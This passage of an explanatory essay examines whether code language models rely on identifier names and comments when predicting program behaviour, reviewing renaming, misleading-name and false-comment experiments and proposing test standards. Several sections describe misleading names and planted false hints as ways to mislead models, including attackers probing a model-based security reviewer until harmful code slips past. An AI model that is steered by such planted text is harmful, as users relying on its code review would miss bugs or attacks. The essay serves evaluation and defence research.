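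The longer inputs can also run different parts of a program or require harder arithmetic, so length may not be the only cause. The results also contain some noise. In 2,397 comparisons across all the models and settings, the longer input turned a right answer into a wrong one 528 times and a wrong answer into a right one 147 times. Each model answered each question only once, so we don't know how many of these answers would change if the researchers asked again.

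Other evidence suggests that models sometimes fail to use an ability they have. In *Post-hoc Attention Steering of Large Language Models for Robust Code Understanding*, Rong, Yadavally and Nguyen (2026) tested whether four older Qwen and DeepSeek models could judge if statements about the outputs of Java programs were true. They changed the programs by renaming identifiers, adding useless code, rearranging the order of execution or making function calls less direct. Accuracy fell by 6 to 12 points across all four kinds of change together.

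In one of their examples, a function called `binomialCoefficient` computes how many ways there are to choose 2 things out of 3. A model first used the name to recognize the formula and answered 3. After the researchers renamed the function and cluttered the code, the model got the same answer by working through the conditions and the loop, so it didn't need the name.

Rong and colleagues then changed the models' attention, which controls how strongly each part of a text influences what a model writes next. Without training the models further, they increased attention to the code that an automatic analysis had marked as possibly affecting the answer. Accuracy on the altered programs rose, often to about the level for the original ones. The extra attention should not have helped so much if the models had been unable to follow the code. But the analysis had already done part of the task by finding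 the relevant lines. The experiment also combines renaming with other changes, so it can't show how much of the loss or the recovery involves names.

### Models that hold up after renaming

The critics' fourth step, that models do worse after renaming, holds more strongly for some models than for others. Gemini 3 Pro lost less than one point on short functions. On the more complex contest programs, DeepSeek V3 scored 99.3% with the original names and 98.6% with neutral ones. Even without descriptive names, these models can evidently work out what such programs return.

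Translation between programming languages provides further evidence. In *Robustness and Trade-offs for Code LLMs on Protected Code*, Wen, Guo and colleagues (2026) asked seven models to translate functions from four languages into Python, then tested the translations. They altered the original functions in five ways, including two kinds of renaming. GPT-4.1's success rate fell slightly, from 92.9% to 90.0%, while Qwen3-Coder-30B's rose from 88.3% to 90.5%. Some weaker models lost more, such as Qwen2.5-Coder-14B, which fell from 71.8% to 59.6%.

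This task is a less direct test of understanding, because a model can translate many programs statement by statement without working out what they return. The functions also came with their problem descriptions when available, so the models may still have been told a function's purpose after the names were removed.

As of early December 2026, no one appears to have published a test of how well models from the second half of the year predict the output of renamed code. The results for GPT-5.6 Sol and DeepSeek V4 Pro come from programs with their original names, so they can't show whether renaming still affects such models.

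The argument from invariance shows that a high score on familiar programs is poor evidence of understanding, because a model may have remembered the answers. But a lower score after renaming doesn't by itself show that the model can't follow the code, since memorization, names that are harder to track, and chance can all cause a drop. Critics have better evidence when wrong answers shift towards what a misleading name suggests, because none of these three explanations predicts that. *On the Lexical Superstition of Large Language Models for Code Comprehension* reports such a shift for several older models.

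## How to tell lost information from misplaced trust

Readers can do worse after a name changes because they have lost a helpful clue or because they believe the new name and disregard the code. Scores can drop by the same amount in both cases, so researchers also have to look at the wrong answers.

Suppose two readers each predict what 100 different functions that count odd numbers will return for the list [1, 2, 3, 5]. With good names, both readers get 90 right. After someone renames every function `count_evens`, both get 75 right. The first reader's 25 wrong answers are a mixture of 0, 2, 4 and other numbers, which suggests more slips in the counting. Of the second reader's 25 wrong answers, 20 are 1, which is how many even numbers the list contains, so this reader evidently believed the name.

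### Comparing three sets of names

Separating lost information from misplaced trust requires three versions of each program, with original, neutral and misleading names. The drop in performance from original to neutral names measures the effect of losing the information in the names. Any further drop from neutral to misleading names must have another cause, because both versions lack that information. That cause may not be trust, since some names are hard to tell apart. In the contest programs that Le and colleagues tested, for example, look-alike names did more harm than misleading ones. But if readers believe the false names, their wrong answers should move towards what those names suggest.

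To test for misplaced trust, a false name has to suggest a particular wrong answer. If a function that counts odd numbers is called `count_evens`, the name suggests 1 for [1, 2, 3, 5], where the correct answer is 3. The name doesn't suggest a wrong answer for [1, 2, 3, 4], which has two odd numbers and two even ones. Researchers also need to know how often readers answer 1 for the first list when the names are neutral, because that might be a common mistake anyway.

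Believing a false name can be reasonable, as the earlier calculation with quick and careful readers showed. When a name conflicts with the code, readers should trust the code only if they read it more reliably than programmers name things. The neutral version also shows how reliably they read code, because the code is their only evidence there.

### Names borrowed from another program

Shen, Xi and colleagues (2026) made this comparison in *On the Lexical Superstition of Large Language Models for Code Comprehension*. For each function, they picked another program at random and replaced the function's name with the other function's name, its parameter names with the other's parameter names in order, and so on. The other program's description gave them a specific wrong answer to look for.

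The researchers used four tasks. In matching, a model classifies a description as fitting a function or not. In search, it ranks functions by how well they fit a description. In summarization, it describes a function in one sentence. In completion, it continues a function from its first line and part of its body, without the written description of the problem. The researchers then run the completed function against tests.

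Every model scored lowest with misleading names in all four tasks. GPT-4o-mini's accuracy in matching fell from 88% with original names to 80% with neutral names and 68% with misleading ones. In search, where a model scores 100 if it always ranks the right function first and 50 if it always ranks it second, OpenAI's Text-embedding-3 fell from 91 to 72 to 47 across the same three conditions. DeepSeek-Coder-V2 completed 86% of functions correctly with original names and 89% with neutral names, so losing the original names did not hurt its accuracy, but misleading names lowered it to 57%.

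Code completion is a doubtful test of misplaced trust, because a function's name is part of the evidence for what code to write. One function was meant to compute the mean absolute deviation, the average distance of numbers from their mean. With names borrowed from other code, it was called `even_odd_count`, and its first line stored the mean in a variable called `even_count`. GPT-3.5 completed it by counting the even and odd numbers and returning the difference. This failed the tests, but a programmer who found the same half-written function might also have concluded that the first line was the mistake.

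Matching has a different weakness, which is that a rejection doesn't reveal what the model thought the function did. Most mistakes in that task were rejections of a true description, because the false descriptions were unrelated to the function and the models nearly always rejected them. GPT-4o-mini accepted 77% of the true descriptions with original names, 59% with neutral names and 39% with misleading ones.

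Shen and colleagues therefore showed the models two descriptions, one of the function and one of the program its names came from, and asked which one fitted the function. The table gives the percentage of correct choices.

| Model | Original names | Neutral names | Misleading names |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 98.98 | 98.98 | 76.11 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2 | 98.98 | 98.63 | 78.66 |
| LLaMA3 70B | 98.63 | 98.63 | 73.27 |
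| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 92.84 | 81.35 | 52.39 |

The first three models did almost equally well with original and neutral names, so they could choose correctly from the code alone. With misleading names, they chose the other program's description for 21% to 27% of the functions. GPT-3.5's score fell 11 points with neutral names and another 29 with misleading ones, so it seems to have both needed the information in the original names and trusted the misleading ones.

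The comparison also changes how to interpret GPT-4o-mini's lower score in matching. With neutral names, the model rejected more true descriptions but could still pick the right one from a pair. Its score fell because it was more likely to answer "no", even though it could still tell what the function did.

With only two options, every wrong answer is the description that matches the false names, even if the model is just confused and guessing. But since a guess is right half the time, GPT-4o-mini would have had to guess on about 48% of the functions to get 24% wrong, and it had judged nearly all of them correctly with neutral names. A third, unrelated description would have shown whether the model was guessing or trusting the names. The summaries provide some of this missing evidence. With misleading names, they resembled the other program's description more than a random one, though they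 still resembled the correct description most.

Whether this trust was misplaced depends on how often names are wrong in ordinary code. GPT-4o-mini was wrong about 1% of the time with neutral names. By the rule for quick and careful readers, it should have followed the code if names are wrong more often than that. Individual names probably are, but it must be very rare for all the names in a function to describe a different program. This partly justifies trusting the names over the model's own reading of the code. The justification is weaker when the names clash with the code at several points, as when a variable called `even_count` holds an average, because one misreading is unlikely to explain all the clashes.

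When Shen and colleagues replaced a single identifier per function, changing the function's name harmed summaries most, followed by changing the name of a parameter and then of a variable inside the function. The function's name had the largest effect even though it appeared only about once in the code on average, compared with about three times for a parameter.

These experiments show that the three-way comparison can detect misplaced trust. But all the models tested date from 2024 or earlier, so the results give little indication of how common misplaced trust is in the leading models of late 2026.

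### When the code is enough, and when it isn't

Descriptions say what a function is for, and names are legitimate evidence of that. Shen and colleagues added a control experiment in which names weren't needed. They asked three models for a variable's type, the kind of value it holds, such as a whole number, a piece of text or a list. From 217 Python projects, they chose 317 variables whose types could be worked out from the nearby code, then gave each variable a neutral name or one that usually goes with another type.

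Changing the names had small and inconsistent effects. GPT-3.5 scored 90.5% with original names, 88.3% with neutral names and 89.0% with misleading ones. In the same order, Llama 3.1 70B scored 90.2%, 90.2% and 87.4%, and GPT-4o-mini scored 82.6%, 79.5% and 84.9%, so GPT-4o-mini did best with misleading names. None of the differences from the scores with original names was statistically significant after correcting for multiple comparisons.

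One explanation is that models rely less on names when the code makes the answer obvious. But the researchers changed only one name per program in this control, whereas in the main experiments they changed every name defined in the function. Most of the types were also simple ones that the models rarely got wrong. The control therefore doesn't show whether a full set of false names would cause more errors when the code determines the answer.

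Renaming can lower accuracy in such cases. In the attention experiment by Rong and colleagues, models judged statements about a program's output. Renaming alone reduced Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy from 76.5% to 40.2% on one collection of programs and from 83.1% to 74.5% on another. Random guesses between true and false would score about 50%, so 40.2% suggests that the model was making systematic mistakes or not giving usable answers.

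When the researchers increased the model's attention to relevant parts of the renamed code, its accuracy rose to 78.3% and 85.5%, slightly above the original scores. They hadn't restored any names, so the code must still have contained what the model needed. The new names in their published example are meaningless strings such as `m_00lI1`, which don't suggest a wrong answer. The drop therefore seems to have happened because the model had trouble finding or following the relevant code once the names were unfamiliar, not because it lost information about the output or trusted a false name.

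The opposite case is a function that depends on code defined elsewhere. Shen and colleagues normally kept the names of external functions and variables, because a reader can't see what they refer to. In a separate experiment, they added a line that gave the external function or variable a neutral name, then used that name in the rest of the code. For comparison, they added a similar but useless block of code without renaming anything external.

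This lowered matching accuracy by a further 2 to 4 points in all four models, compared with code that already had neutral names and a useless block. The external names evidently helped when they appeared where the program used them. Each still occurred once in the added line, though, so part of the difficulty may have been in connecting the two names. The useless block alone lowered GPT-3.5's matching accuracy from 78% to 64%, even with all the original names in place, so an experimenter could easily blame names for the effect of something else.

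### False comments in working code

Comments allow a cleaner test, because an experimenter can add a false one without removing anything. If a model then does worse, lost information can't be the reason. In *CodeCrash*, Lam, Huang and colleagues (2025) deleted all the comments from two collections of Python programs, then asked 17 models to predict the programs' outputs with and without various additions and changes, including false comments.

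The researchers tested three kinds of misleading text. They added comments that made general false claims, for instance that a variable had no effect on the result. They also inserted such claims as messages for the program to print, and they wrote hints that pointed to a plausible but wrong output. On contest programs, when the models had to answer immediately, neutral names lowered their accuracy by 8 points on average, false comments by 16, printed messages by 15 and false hints by 18.

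The general claims don't point to any particular output, so the wrong answers don't show whether the models trusted the claims or were merely distracted by them. The hints are better evidence of trust, but following them may be reasonable for a model that answers immediately. GPT-4o got only 65% of the contest questions right without a hint. If most comments are accurate, a comment about the output is better evidence than such an unreliable reading of the code.

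If that argument is right, the hints should lose influence when the model can read the code more accurately, and for GPT-4o they did. When it wrote out its reasoning, it scored 94.4% without a hint and 94.8% with a false one. DeepSeek V3's score fell only from 92.1% to 90.0% with a false hint, compared with a 20-point drop when it had to answer immediately. The general false comments still lowered GPT-4o's score to 87.5% and DeepSeek V3's to 70.2% when the models wrote out their reasoning.

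The errors of OpenAI's o3-mini, a model trained to reason, are much harder to defend as a rational use of evidence. At high reasoning effort, it answered every contest question correctly without a hint. It still scored 99.8% after Lam and colleagues gave the programs neutral names, rewrote their conditions and added useless code. With a false hint, it scored 71.6%. It also wrote more than three times as much reasoning, so it wasn't simply copying the hint to shorten its work. At low effort, its score fell less, by about 20 points.

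This looks like overweighting by the definition used for `count_evens`, since the model could trace these programs almost perfectly and the hints still changed its answers. Accuracy alone doesn't show whether the model misread the code to fit the hint, or worked out the right output and then deferred to the comment as a statement of what the questioner wanted. Two other reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, lost about one point or less with the same hints.

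A model can work out a program's correct output and still fail. On 4 of 479 contest questions, QwQ-32B wrote an enormous amount of reasoning after reading a false hint. Lam and colleagues found that in these cases it first reached the correct output, then began to doubt it because of the hint. It repeated its checks, became less and less coherent, and finished by writing "Hmm" thousands of times.

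### Recognizing algorithms without names

Removing names can also make a model more accurate, if it had been relying on them too much. In *Combining Static Code Analysis and Large Language Models Improves Correctness and Performance*, Neumüller, Boll and colleagues (2026) asked three models to find seven algorithms, including bubble sort, in more than 70,000 Java methods from real projects. The models scored each method on how likely it was to implement a given algorithm. The researchers then replaced the identifiers with random names and asked again.

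The table gives precision and recall as percentages. Precision is the share of reported methods that implemented the algorithm, and recall is the share of real implementations that the model found.

| Model | Precision, original names | Precision, random names | Recall, original names | Recall, random names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 60 | 65 | 92 | 88 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 67 | 79 | 80 | 84 |
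| Mixtral 8x22B | 59 | 76 | 90 | 85 |

Neumüller and colleagues write that recall fell by 4 to 5 points for every model without the names, but their detailed results show Llama's rising by 4 points. The other two models' lower recall is what we would expect if names such as `bubbleSort` had been useful clues. All three models also raised fewer false alarms without the names. The researchers suggest that generic names had misled the models, as when a method called `sort` uses an algorithm other than bubble sort. Such a name is accurate, so the mistake would be to infer a specific algorithm from it.

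Greater caution about unfamiliar code would also raise a model's precision and lower its recall, which could explain part of the change for GPT-4o mini and Mixtral. It can't explain Llama's results, because answering yes less often wouldn't lead a model to find more of the real implementations. Llama evidently judged the code better without its original names.

False alarms are mistakes about what the code does. Whether a method implements bubble sort depends on its steps, whatever its name, so a false alarm means the model misjudged those steps or didn't examine them closely enough. The models date from 2024 and mostly answered without written reasoning, so newer ones might make fewer of these mistakes.

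### Correct descriptions beside wrong names

A model can understand code and still use a wrong name in its output. In *Poisoned Identifiers Survive LLM Deobfuscation*, Guzmán Lorenzo (2026) asked Claude Opus 4.6 to write readable versions of JavaScript programs. A tool had made the programs hard to read by rearranging the code and moving many of its names into an encoded table.

Guzmán Lorenzo had put false names into the programs before scrambling them. One program simulated points that push each other apart. Its setting for the strength of the repulsion was called `attraction`, and its setting for damping, which slows the points down, was called `amplification`. Claude kept false names in all eight ordinary runs on this program, and in all five on a second program that finds a path between two places.

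But in 15 of 17 runs on the first program, Claude also described the operation correctly in its comments or explanation. For instance, it left a setting named `attraction` but wrote "Repulsion force strength" beside it, so it had understood the behaviour even though it repeated the label. Guzmán Lorenzo was the only person who scored these descriptions and knew which names were false, so the exact count is less certain than the contrast between comments and code.

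The request gave Claude a reason to keep the names. They were the original names, though they fitted badly, and someone who asks for a readable version of a scrambled program may want those back. Claude even kept `combustion` in place of repulsion in all five runs, although combustion has nothing to do with the calculation. Claude therefore probably hadn't accepted the names as descriptions of the code.

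Changing the request had a large effect. When Guzmán Lorenzo asked for a fresh implementation instead, `attraction` appeared in only one of five runs and `amplification` in none. The path-finding program had correct names every time. But three different instructions to check the names changed nothing. One included a warning that the names might be deliberately false, yet both false names remained in all nine runs. These results come from two programs and almost entirely from one model, so they may not hold more widely.

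A repeated label can still cause harm, because the next reader may trust it. In a small follow-up, Guzmán Lorenzo gave the readable but misnamed code to a new copy of the model and asked it to verify each name. The model pointed out wrong names in two of three attempts but never corrected all of them in the code.

### Warnings and retraining

No remedy can restore the information lost when the original names are removed. Readers who recognize that the new names are false can at best ignore them, so the target for a remedy should be the score with neutral names. Matching the score with the original names is usually too much to expect.

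Warnings help some models, especially when they can reason before answering. Lam and colleagues told models to ignore comments and anything else in the program that wasn't code. On contest programs with false comments, this raised DeepSeek V3's score from 39.7% to only 41.8% when it had to answer immediately. When it could write out its reasoning first, its score rose from 70.2% to 82.1%, regaining more than half of what it had lost because of the comments.

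Shen and colleagues tried two kinds of warning when models summarized code. They either showed the models examples of misleading names with correct answers, or told them that the names might have changed and asked them to substitute neutral ones before answering. Several scores with misleading names improved, and scores with original names hardly changed. But no warning raised the scores with misleading names to the level of those with original names.

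The researchers also retrained smaller models on code with neutral names, or on an equal mixture of that and ordinary code. The table shows the results for CodeT5, an older code model, scored out of 100 by how much its summaries overlap with reference summaries.

| Training code | Original names | Neutral names | Misleading names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original names | 22.64 | 16.75 | 11.69 |
| Neutral names | 20.85 | 19.24 | 14.95 |
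| Equal mixture | 22.68 | 19.28 | 12.34 |

Training on neutral names raised CodeT5's score with misleading names by 3.3 points but lowered its score with the original names by 1.8. Training on the mixture avoided that drop and helped just as much with neutral names, but it hardly helped with misleading ones. It widened the gap between the scores with neutral and misleading names from 5.1 points to 6.9, and the gap also widened in the two other retrained models. These models seem to have learned to manage without informative names while still relying on whatever names appeared informative, even misleading ones.

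Overlap with a reference is a crude measure, because a summary scores higher if it contains the right words. GPT-3.5's summaries scored 18.8 for intact code, 15.0 for intact code with neutral names, and still 15.0 when Shen and colleagues put all the words and symbols of each function in random order. A small gain on this measure is therefore weak evidence that a model has learned to follow programs better.

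### Subtracting the influence of names

To explain how they stopped a list called `f` from making "open" a likely name for a sorting function, Gao and colleagues drew the influences on a prediction as arrows:

```
names ----------------------------------> prediction
rest of the code -----------------------> prediction
names and code --> combined knowledge --> prediction
```

They regard the first arrow as misleading, because it leaves out the code, and the other two as useful. For each arrow, the model scores every possible answer. Z_T is the score from the names alone, Z_F is the score from the code without its names, and Z_K is the score from both together. During training, the final prediction uses the average of the three.

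When the trained model is in use, the researchers subtract a share α of the direct influence of the names. To isolate that influence, they ask what the model would predict from the names if it had no information about the code. With missing information, every answer gets the same score, so those terms don't affect which answer wins. What remains, apart from a constant factor, is

final score = Z_F + Z_K + (1 − α) × Z_T

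Suppose the code without names gives "sort" a score of 2 and "open" a score of 1. With names and code together, the scores are 2 and 1.5, and with the name `f` alone they are 0 and 2. If α is 0, the three scores add up to 4 for "sort" and 4.5 for "open", so "open" wins. If α is 0.6, the name alone adds only 0.8 to the total for "open", and "sort" wins by 4 to 3.3.

The paper's introduction credits CodeBERT with the gains mentioned earlier, 37.9% on renamed programs and 0.5% on the originals. In the detailed results, those gains belong to another model, NCS. CodeBERT gained 45.6% on the renamed programs but lost 0.8% on the originals, mainly because it did worse in JavaScript and Ruby, the two languages with the least training data. The loss on the originals weakens the evidence that CodeBERT had been relying too heavily on names in ordinary programs.

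The subtraction also accounts for only part of the improvement. On renamed PHP programs, the new training, in which CodeBERT learned to make predictions without names, raised its score by 7.9 points, from 23.4 to 31.3. Adding the subtraction, which was designed to remove the influence of names, raised it by another 4.5 points, to 35.8.

Tests with different values of α show that the direct influence of names isn't wholly misleading. On renamed programs, scores kept rising as α increased to 1, which removes that influence completely. On the original programs, scores peaked at around 0.6 and then fell, so the names alone must have supplied some useful evidence. The right amount of influence to remove therefore depends on how often names are wrong in the programs the model will read.

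## What robustness tests should require of models

A robustness test counts some changed answers as failures, so its designers first have to decide which answers should stay the same. They could hold models to any of four standards:

- Invariance: a model should give the same answer under every consistent renaming.
- Settled questions: a model should give the same answer under every renaming if the code settles the question, and may use the names if it doesn't.
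- Reporting: a model should notice when a name and the code clash, and point it out.
- Human parity: a model should do no worse than competent programmers.

The same model can pass one of these and fail another, even on a function as short as `count_evens`.

### The same answer under every name

Hooda, Christodorescu and colleagues (2024), in *Do Large Code Models Understand Programming Concepts?*, treat invariance as a sign of understanding. They gave ten models the beginning of a program and a description of the problem it should solve. They then changed the variable names, either to random five-character strings or by shuffling the existing names, and checked whether the completed programs still passed their tests. The effect of renaming on one program is

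|A(renamed) − A(original)|

where A is 1 if the completed program passes and 0 if it fails. According to Hooda and colleagues, a model that understands that names don't affect behaviour should have an average effect of 0.

Requiring renaming to have an effect of 0 is fair in this experiment, because the model still has a description of what to write. But a model that fails every program before and after renaming also has an effect of 0, so the measure means little unless researchers report accuracy with it.

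Tests should not require invariance when the question is whether a function has a bug. Suppose a reviewer sees the two-line function that counts odd numbers. If it is named `count_odds`, the right answer is "no". If it is named `f`, nobody can tell without knowing its purpose. If it is named `count_evens`, the right answer is "probably" (68% on the figures used earlier). A model that flags `count_evens` as a likely bug would fail an invariance test because its answer changed with the name, while a model that answers "no bug" all three times would pass despite missing the mistake.

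The standard comes from metamorphic testing, which checks software when the correct output is hard to know. A tester picks a relation that should hold between several runs and looks for violations. For example, shuffling a list shouldn't change its sorted version. *Metamorphic Testing of Deep Code Models* (2025), a review of such tests, found that the vast majority of studies use changes that preserve what the program does. Those changes preserve the right answer to questions about behaviour, but not always to questions about intent.

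Calls to unseen functions cause a similar problem. A reader who sees `return price * tax_rate(country)` without the definition of `tax_rate` can reasonably say that the line computes the tax on a price. If the function is named `f7`, the reader can only say that the line multiplies the price by something. To give the same answer both times, a model would have to ignore good evidence in the first case or invent a purpose in the second.

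Robustness tests can reasonably require invariance for some questions about decompiled code. A decompiler turns machine code back into readable source code, usually with placeholders instead of the original names. A model should still be able to work out what a short decompiled function returns, but it can't be expected to recover a purpose that only the names revealed.

### Where the code settles the question

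The settled-questions standard requires a model to give the same answer when names change, but only if the code settles the question. If `count_evens` returns 3 for [1, 2, 3, 5], the model should say so whatever the function is called. Its answer about whether the function has a bug may change with the name, because the name is evidence of what the function was meant to do. The model may also use the name `tax_rate` to infer what it means, unless the test supplies the definition.

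Researchers need a rule for deciding which questions a reader can answer from the code alone. Shen and colleagues call a piece of code self-contained if it defines everything a reader needs to interpret it. The rule has to apply to each question separately, because self-contained code can determine what a program returns without showing its purpose.

Cases are harder to judge when the code determines the output but the model can't work it out in practice, as with the eighty-line function `sort_ascending`. A model that gets 99% of outputs right with neutral names has little reason to follow a false name, but if it gets only 40% right, following the name may be its best policy. A test should at least give that model credit for flagging its answer as a guess.

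When the code doesn't settle the question, the standard allows a model to use the names but doesn't specify how much weight to give them. A test can check the weighting by asking for probabilities. Of the functions that a model rates 70% likely to have a bug, about 70% should have one. A model that relies too heavily on names would be overconfident whenever the names are unreliable.

### Noticing and reporting a clash

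A programmer who asks what `count_evens` returns needs the answer 3, and would also want to know that the function counts odd numbers. A model that gives only the number meets the settled-questions standard. The reporting standard also requires it to point out that the name and the code don't match. The model doesn't have to determine which one is wrong, because it often lacks the information to do so.

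This standard doesn't apply when there is no visible conflict between a name and the code. A reader who can't see the definition of `tax_rate` can't check whether the name fits, and placeholder names in decompiled code don't describe anything, so they can't be wrong. If somebody replaces those placeholders with guesses about what each function does, later readers should check the guesses against the code.

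A model could pass a badly designed reporting test by flagging every function, so the test also needs plenty of well-named functions. Suppose 20 of 1,000 functions have misleading names, and a model flags 90% of those and 5% of the others. It will raise 18 correct warnings and 49 false ones. Only about 27% of its warnings will be right, and programmers would probably stop reading them.

The instructions must also allow a model to warn of a clash. Spiess and colleagues used an answer-only prompt, so a model that detected a clash could not have mentioned it without violating the instructions.

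A model can notice a problem and still ignore it in its answer. *DERELAB* (2026) tests whether models revise a conclusion when new evidence counts against it. Several models correctly labelled the new evidence as weakening the conclusion, but still answered in the same turn that the conclusion followed. A test of names should therefore score whether a model warns that a name is misleading separately from whether its answer is correct.

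### No worse than competent people

Human programmers also make mistakes when names are misleading, so it may seem unfair to demand more of a model. To compare the two properly, researchers have to separate what a reader knows from what the reader shows in a particular test. The psychologist Chaz Firestone calls these competence and performance in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (2020).

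Babies seem to know that objects fall, even though they drop their toys as if they didn't. When psychologists show them a puppet show in which an unsupported object floats, they stare at it for longer, as though surprised. They seem to lack only control of their hands. Removing an obstacle can also confirm that an ability is missing. Researchers taught a chimpanzee sign language in case its vocal tract was preventing it from speaking. It learned some words and short phrases but not the grammar, which is better evidence of a real difference in ability than its silence had been.

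Firestone recommends three ways to make comparisons between people and machines fairer: give the machine human limits, give people the machine's limits, or adapt the task to each. An image classifier that could only choose from a fixed list of labels had labelled a meaningless pattern a crossword puzzle, which looked like a bizarre mistake. In one experiment, people who had to choose from a few of the same labels agreed with the classifier more often than chance would predict.

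In tests of code, the most obvious difference between the conditions for programmers and models is time to work. Comparing a programmer who has a pencil and several minutes with a model that must answer immediately would be unfair. Researchers could let the model write out its steps, or give the programmer only a few seconds.

A test's instructions can also make a model look less capable than it is. Spiess and colleagues tested three leading models on inputs that make a program stop with an error. With the usual prompt, which asked for an output and didn't mention errors, GPT-5.2 predicted the right error only 15% of the time. When the researchers added an example and an instruction to report errors, it was right 81% of the time. Gemini 3 Pro improved from 49% to 98%. The models could evidently recognize most of these errors, but often didn't report them until the prompt asked them to.

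### How content affects logical reasoning

People's reliance on familiar words extends well beyond programming. Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues (2024), in *Language models, like humans, show content effects on reasoning tasks*, give this argument as an example:

Every student reads, and some readers write essays, so some students must write essays.

The argument "all students are readers, some readers write essays, so some students write essays" is invalid, because the readers who write essays might all be non-students. Many people still accept it, but far fewer accept an argument of the same form that ends with "some students are professors". Form alone determines whether an argument is valid, just as code alone determines what a self-contained program returns. Replacing "write essays" with "are professors" is therefore much like renaming a variable, yet it changes people's answers.

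Lampinen and colleagues found the same bias in every language model they tested on such arguments, including versions of PaLM 2 and GPT-3.5. These are old models, but *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives* (2025) found a significant bias of this kind in most of the 14 models it tested.

The researchers also used the Wason selection task, in which people see four cards marked D, F, 3 and 7. Each card has a letter on one side and a number on the other. People must choose which cards to turn over to check the rule that a card with a D has a 3 on the back. The right choice is D and 7, because only a D paired with a number other than 3 would break the rule. Most people choose D and 3. They do much better when the cards show "beer", "soda", "25" and "16" and the rule is that anyone drinking alcohol must be at least 21, even though the logic is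 the same.

Failing an invariance test doesn't prove that a reader can't reason, because otherwise these results would show that most people can't. More plausibly, people can reason but often rely on what they already believe, particularly when the problem is hard or they answer quickly. In the Wason task, people who took longer were more accurate. Writing out the reasoning also helped some of the stronger models rely more on logic and less on content.

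Lampinen and colleagues suggest two possible origins for the bias in models. The models may have copied human mistakes from their training text, or they may have learned, as people do, that believable conclusions are usually true, which helps with most of the text they encounter. The second explanation resembles the argument for relying on names. Both explain how a capable reader could give a wrong answer.

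### How high the human standard is

A model could match human performance and still be too unreliable for most uses, because the human standard can be very low. Le, Nguyen and Nguyen compared their models with students, who got only about 40% of the outputs right when the code had its original names. Lampinen and colleagues cite a study in which even academic mathematicians solved fewer than half of the abstract Wason problems.

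Critics can also set the human standard too high by comparing models with an ideal programmer who is never misled. *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* calls scoring machines against an inflated idea of human ability "anthropofabulation". Names can mislead real professionals too, as those in `replaceChars` did.

To avoid both mistakes, researchers need to test people and models on the same questions. *A framework for rigorous evaluation of human performance* recommends this, along with an adequate sample of people who haven't seen the task before. The choice of people also matters, because an undergraduate is a poor benchmark for decompiled code if the model is meant to assist a specialist who reads such code every day.

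Human parity is most useful as a standard when the dispute is about whether models understand programs. If competent programmers make the same mistake as a model under the same conditions, the mistake is weak evidence that the model lacks understanding, but the model may still not be good enough to use.

### The case for a higher standard for tools

Firestone distinguishes the question of whether machines resemble people from the engineering goal of building machines. Someone choosing a code review tool cares mainly about the engineering. People use tools partly to make up for their own weaknesses. A compiler, for example, would be useless if it misread programs as often as programmers do.

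Scale is another reason to demand more of models. A programmer who trusts a false name makes a mistake in one review, but a popular model may repeat it in thousands of projects. Having the same model review the code again doesn't necessarily help. If two people each miss 20% of bugs independently, they will both miss only 4% of them, but two copies of a model that tend to miss the same bugs may still miss nearly 20% together. An attacker with access to the model can also try names in private until one misleads it, which is much harder with a human reviewer.

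A model can be worth using even if it is sometimes misled. If it is misled less often than the reviewers it would replace, refusing to use it would let more bugs through. If it works alongside reviewers, their performance with the model should be compared with their performance without it. Even a model that is misled fairly often could help them by catching bugs they miss, though it could also do harm if they stop checking for themselves.

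The right standard for a tool depends on what would be used in its place and how much harm its mistakes could do. Matching human programmers may be enough for a model that drafts summaries for them to correct, but not for one that approves changes to a bank's software by itself.

### What an average score can hide

Choosing between models means deciding how much weight to give each kind of name. Suppose 90% of the programs two models will read have good names, 8% have neutral names and 2% have misleading ones. The table shows invented accuracy scores for the two models.

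| Names | Share of programs | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 90% | 95 | 85 |
| Neutral | 8% | 80 | 85 |
| Misleading | 2% | 60 | 85 |

Model A's average accuracy is 0.90 × 95% + 0.08 × 80% + 0.02 × 60% = 93.1%, and Model B's is 85%. Model B satisfies the invariance standard on average, while Model A's accuracy depends heavily on names. A programmer working on ordinary code should still prefer Model A because it gives more right answers.

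If every program has either good or misleading names, and *q* is the share with misleading ones, Model A's average score is 95 − 35*q* and Model B's is 85. Model B is therefore better when *q* exceeds 10/35, or about 29%. Ordinary code is unlikely to contain that many misleading names, so Model A is probably the better choice for it. But if all the names are neutral, as they can be in decompiled code, Model B scores higher, 85 to 80.

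The averages are a poor guide to security review, because an attacker can choose names that hide harmful code. The 2% of programs with misleading names might then include most of the dangerous ones. In 1,000 reviews with the shares above, Model A would make 69 mistakes and Model B 150, but 8 of Model A's mistakes would involve misleading names, compared with 3 of Model B's. Model B is the better choice if each mistake involving misleading names does more than about 17 times as much harm as any other mistake.

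Even these figures assume that misleading names stay rare. If attackers learn that such names work, they will use them more often. They can also make several attempts. If each has an independent 40% chance of getting past Model A, at least one of three will succeed 78% of the time. For Model B, at 15% per attempt, the figure is 39%.

Model B's accuracy stays at 85%, but it may not be right about the same programs each time. Renaming might turn 15% of its answers from right to wrong and another 15% from wrong to right, which would leave the average the same although 30% of the answers had changed. The formula used by Hooda and colleagues would detect this because it counts changes in both directions. *Robustness of LLM-Generated SystemVerilog Assertions to Semantics-Preserving RTL Transformations* (2026), which tests models that write formal checks for chip designs, reports changes from right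 to wrong as a separate measure.

In *Semantic-Preserving Transformations as Mutation Operators*, Hort, Vidziunas and Moonen (2025) used two older language models to decide whether C and C++ functions had security flaws. They then made changes that shouldn't have affected the functions' behaviour, such as altering spaces, comments or code that never runs. The models changed their verdicts in 49% of cases, from "vulnerable" to "not vulnerable" in 25% and the other way in 24%. Because these shifts nearly cancelled out, someone who looked only at the number of warnings would hardly have noticed them. The models were right only about 64% of the time to begin with, so much of the instability may come from verdicts that were close to guesses.

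### What a valid test needs

Before testing models on altered programs, researchers should check that the alterations preserve the programs' behaviour. Hort and colleagues examined 39 changes that four published projects had described as doing so. They inspected up to 20 altered functions for each change and found that 23 of the 39 altered the code's behaviour. The changes were of many kinds, so this isn't an error rate for renaming, but it shows that researchers can't safely assume published software for making such changes is correct.

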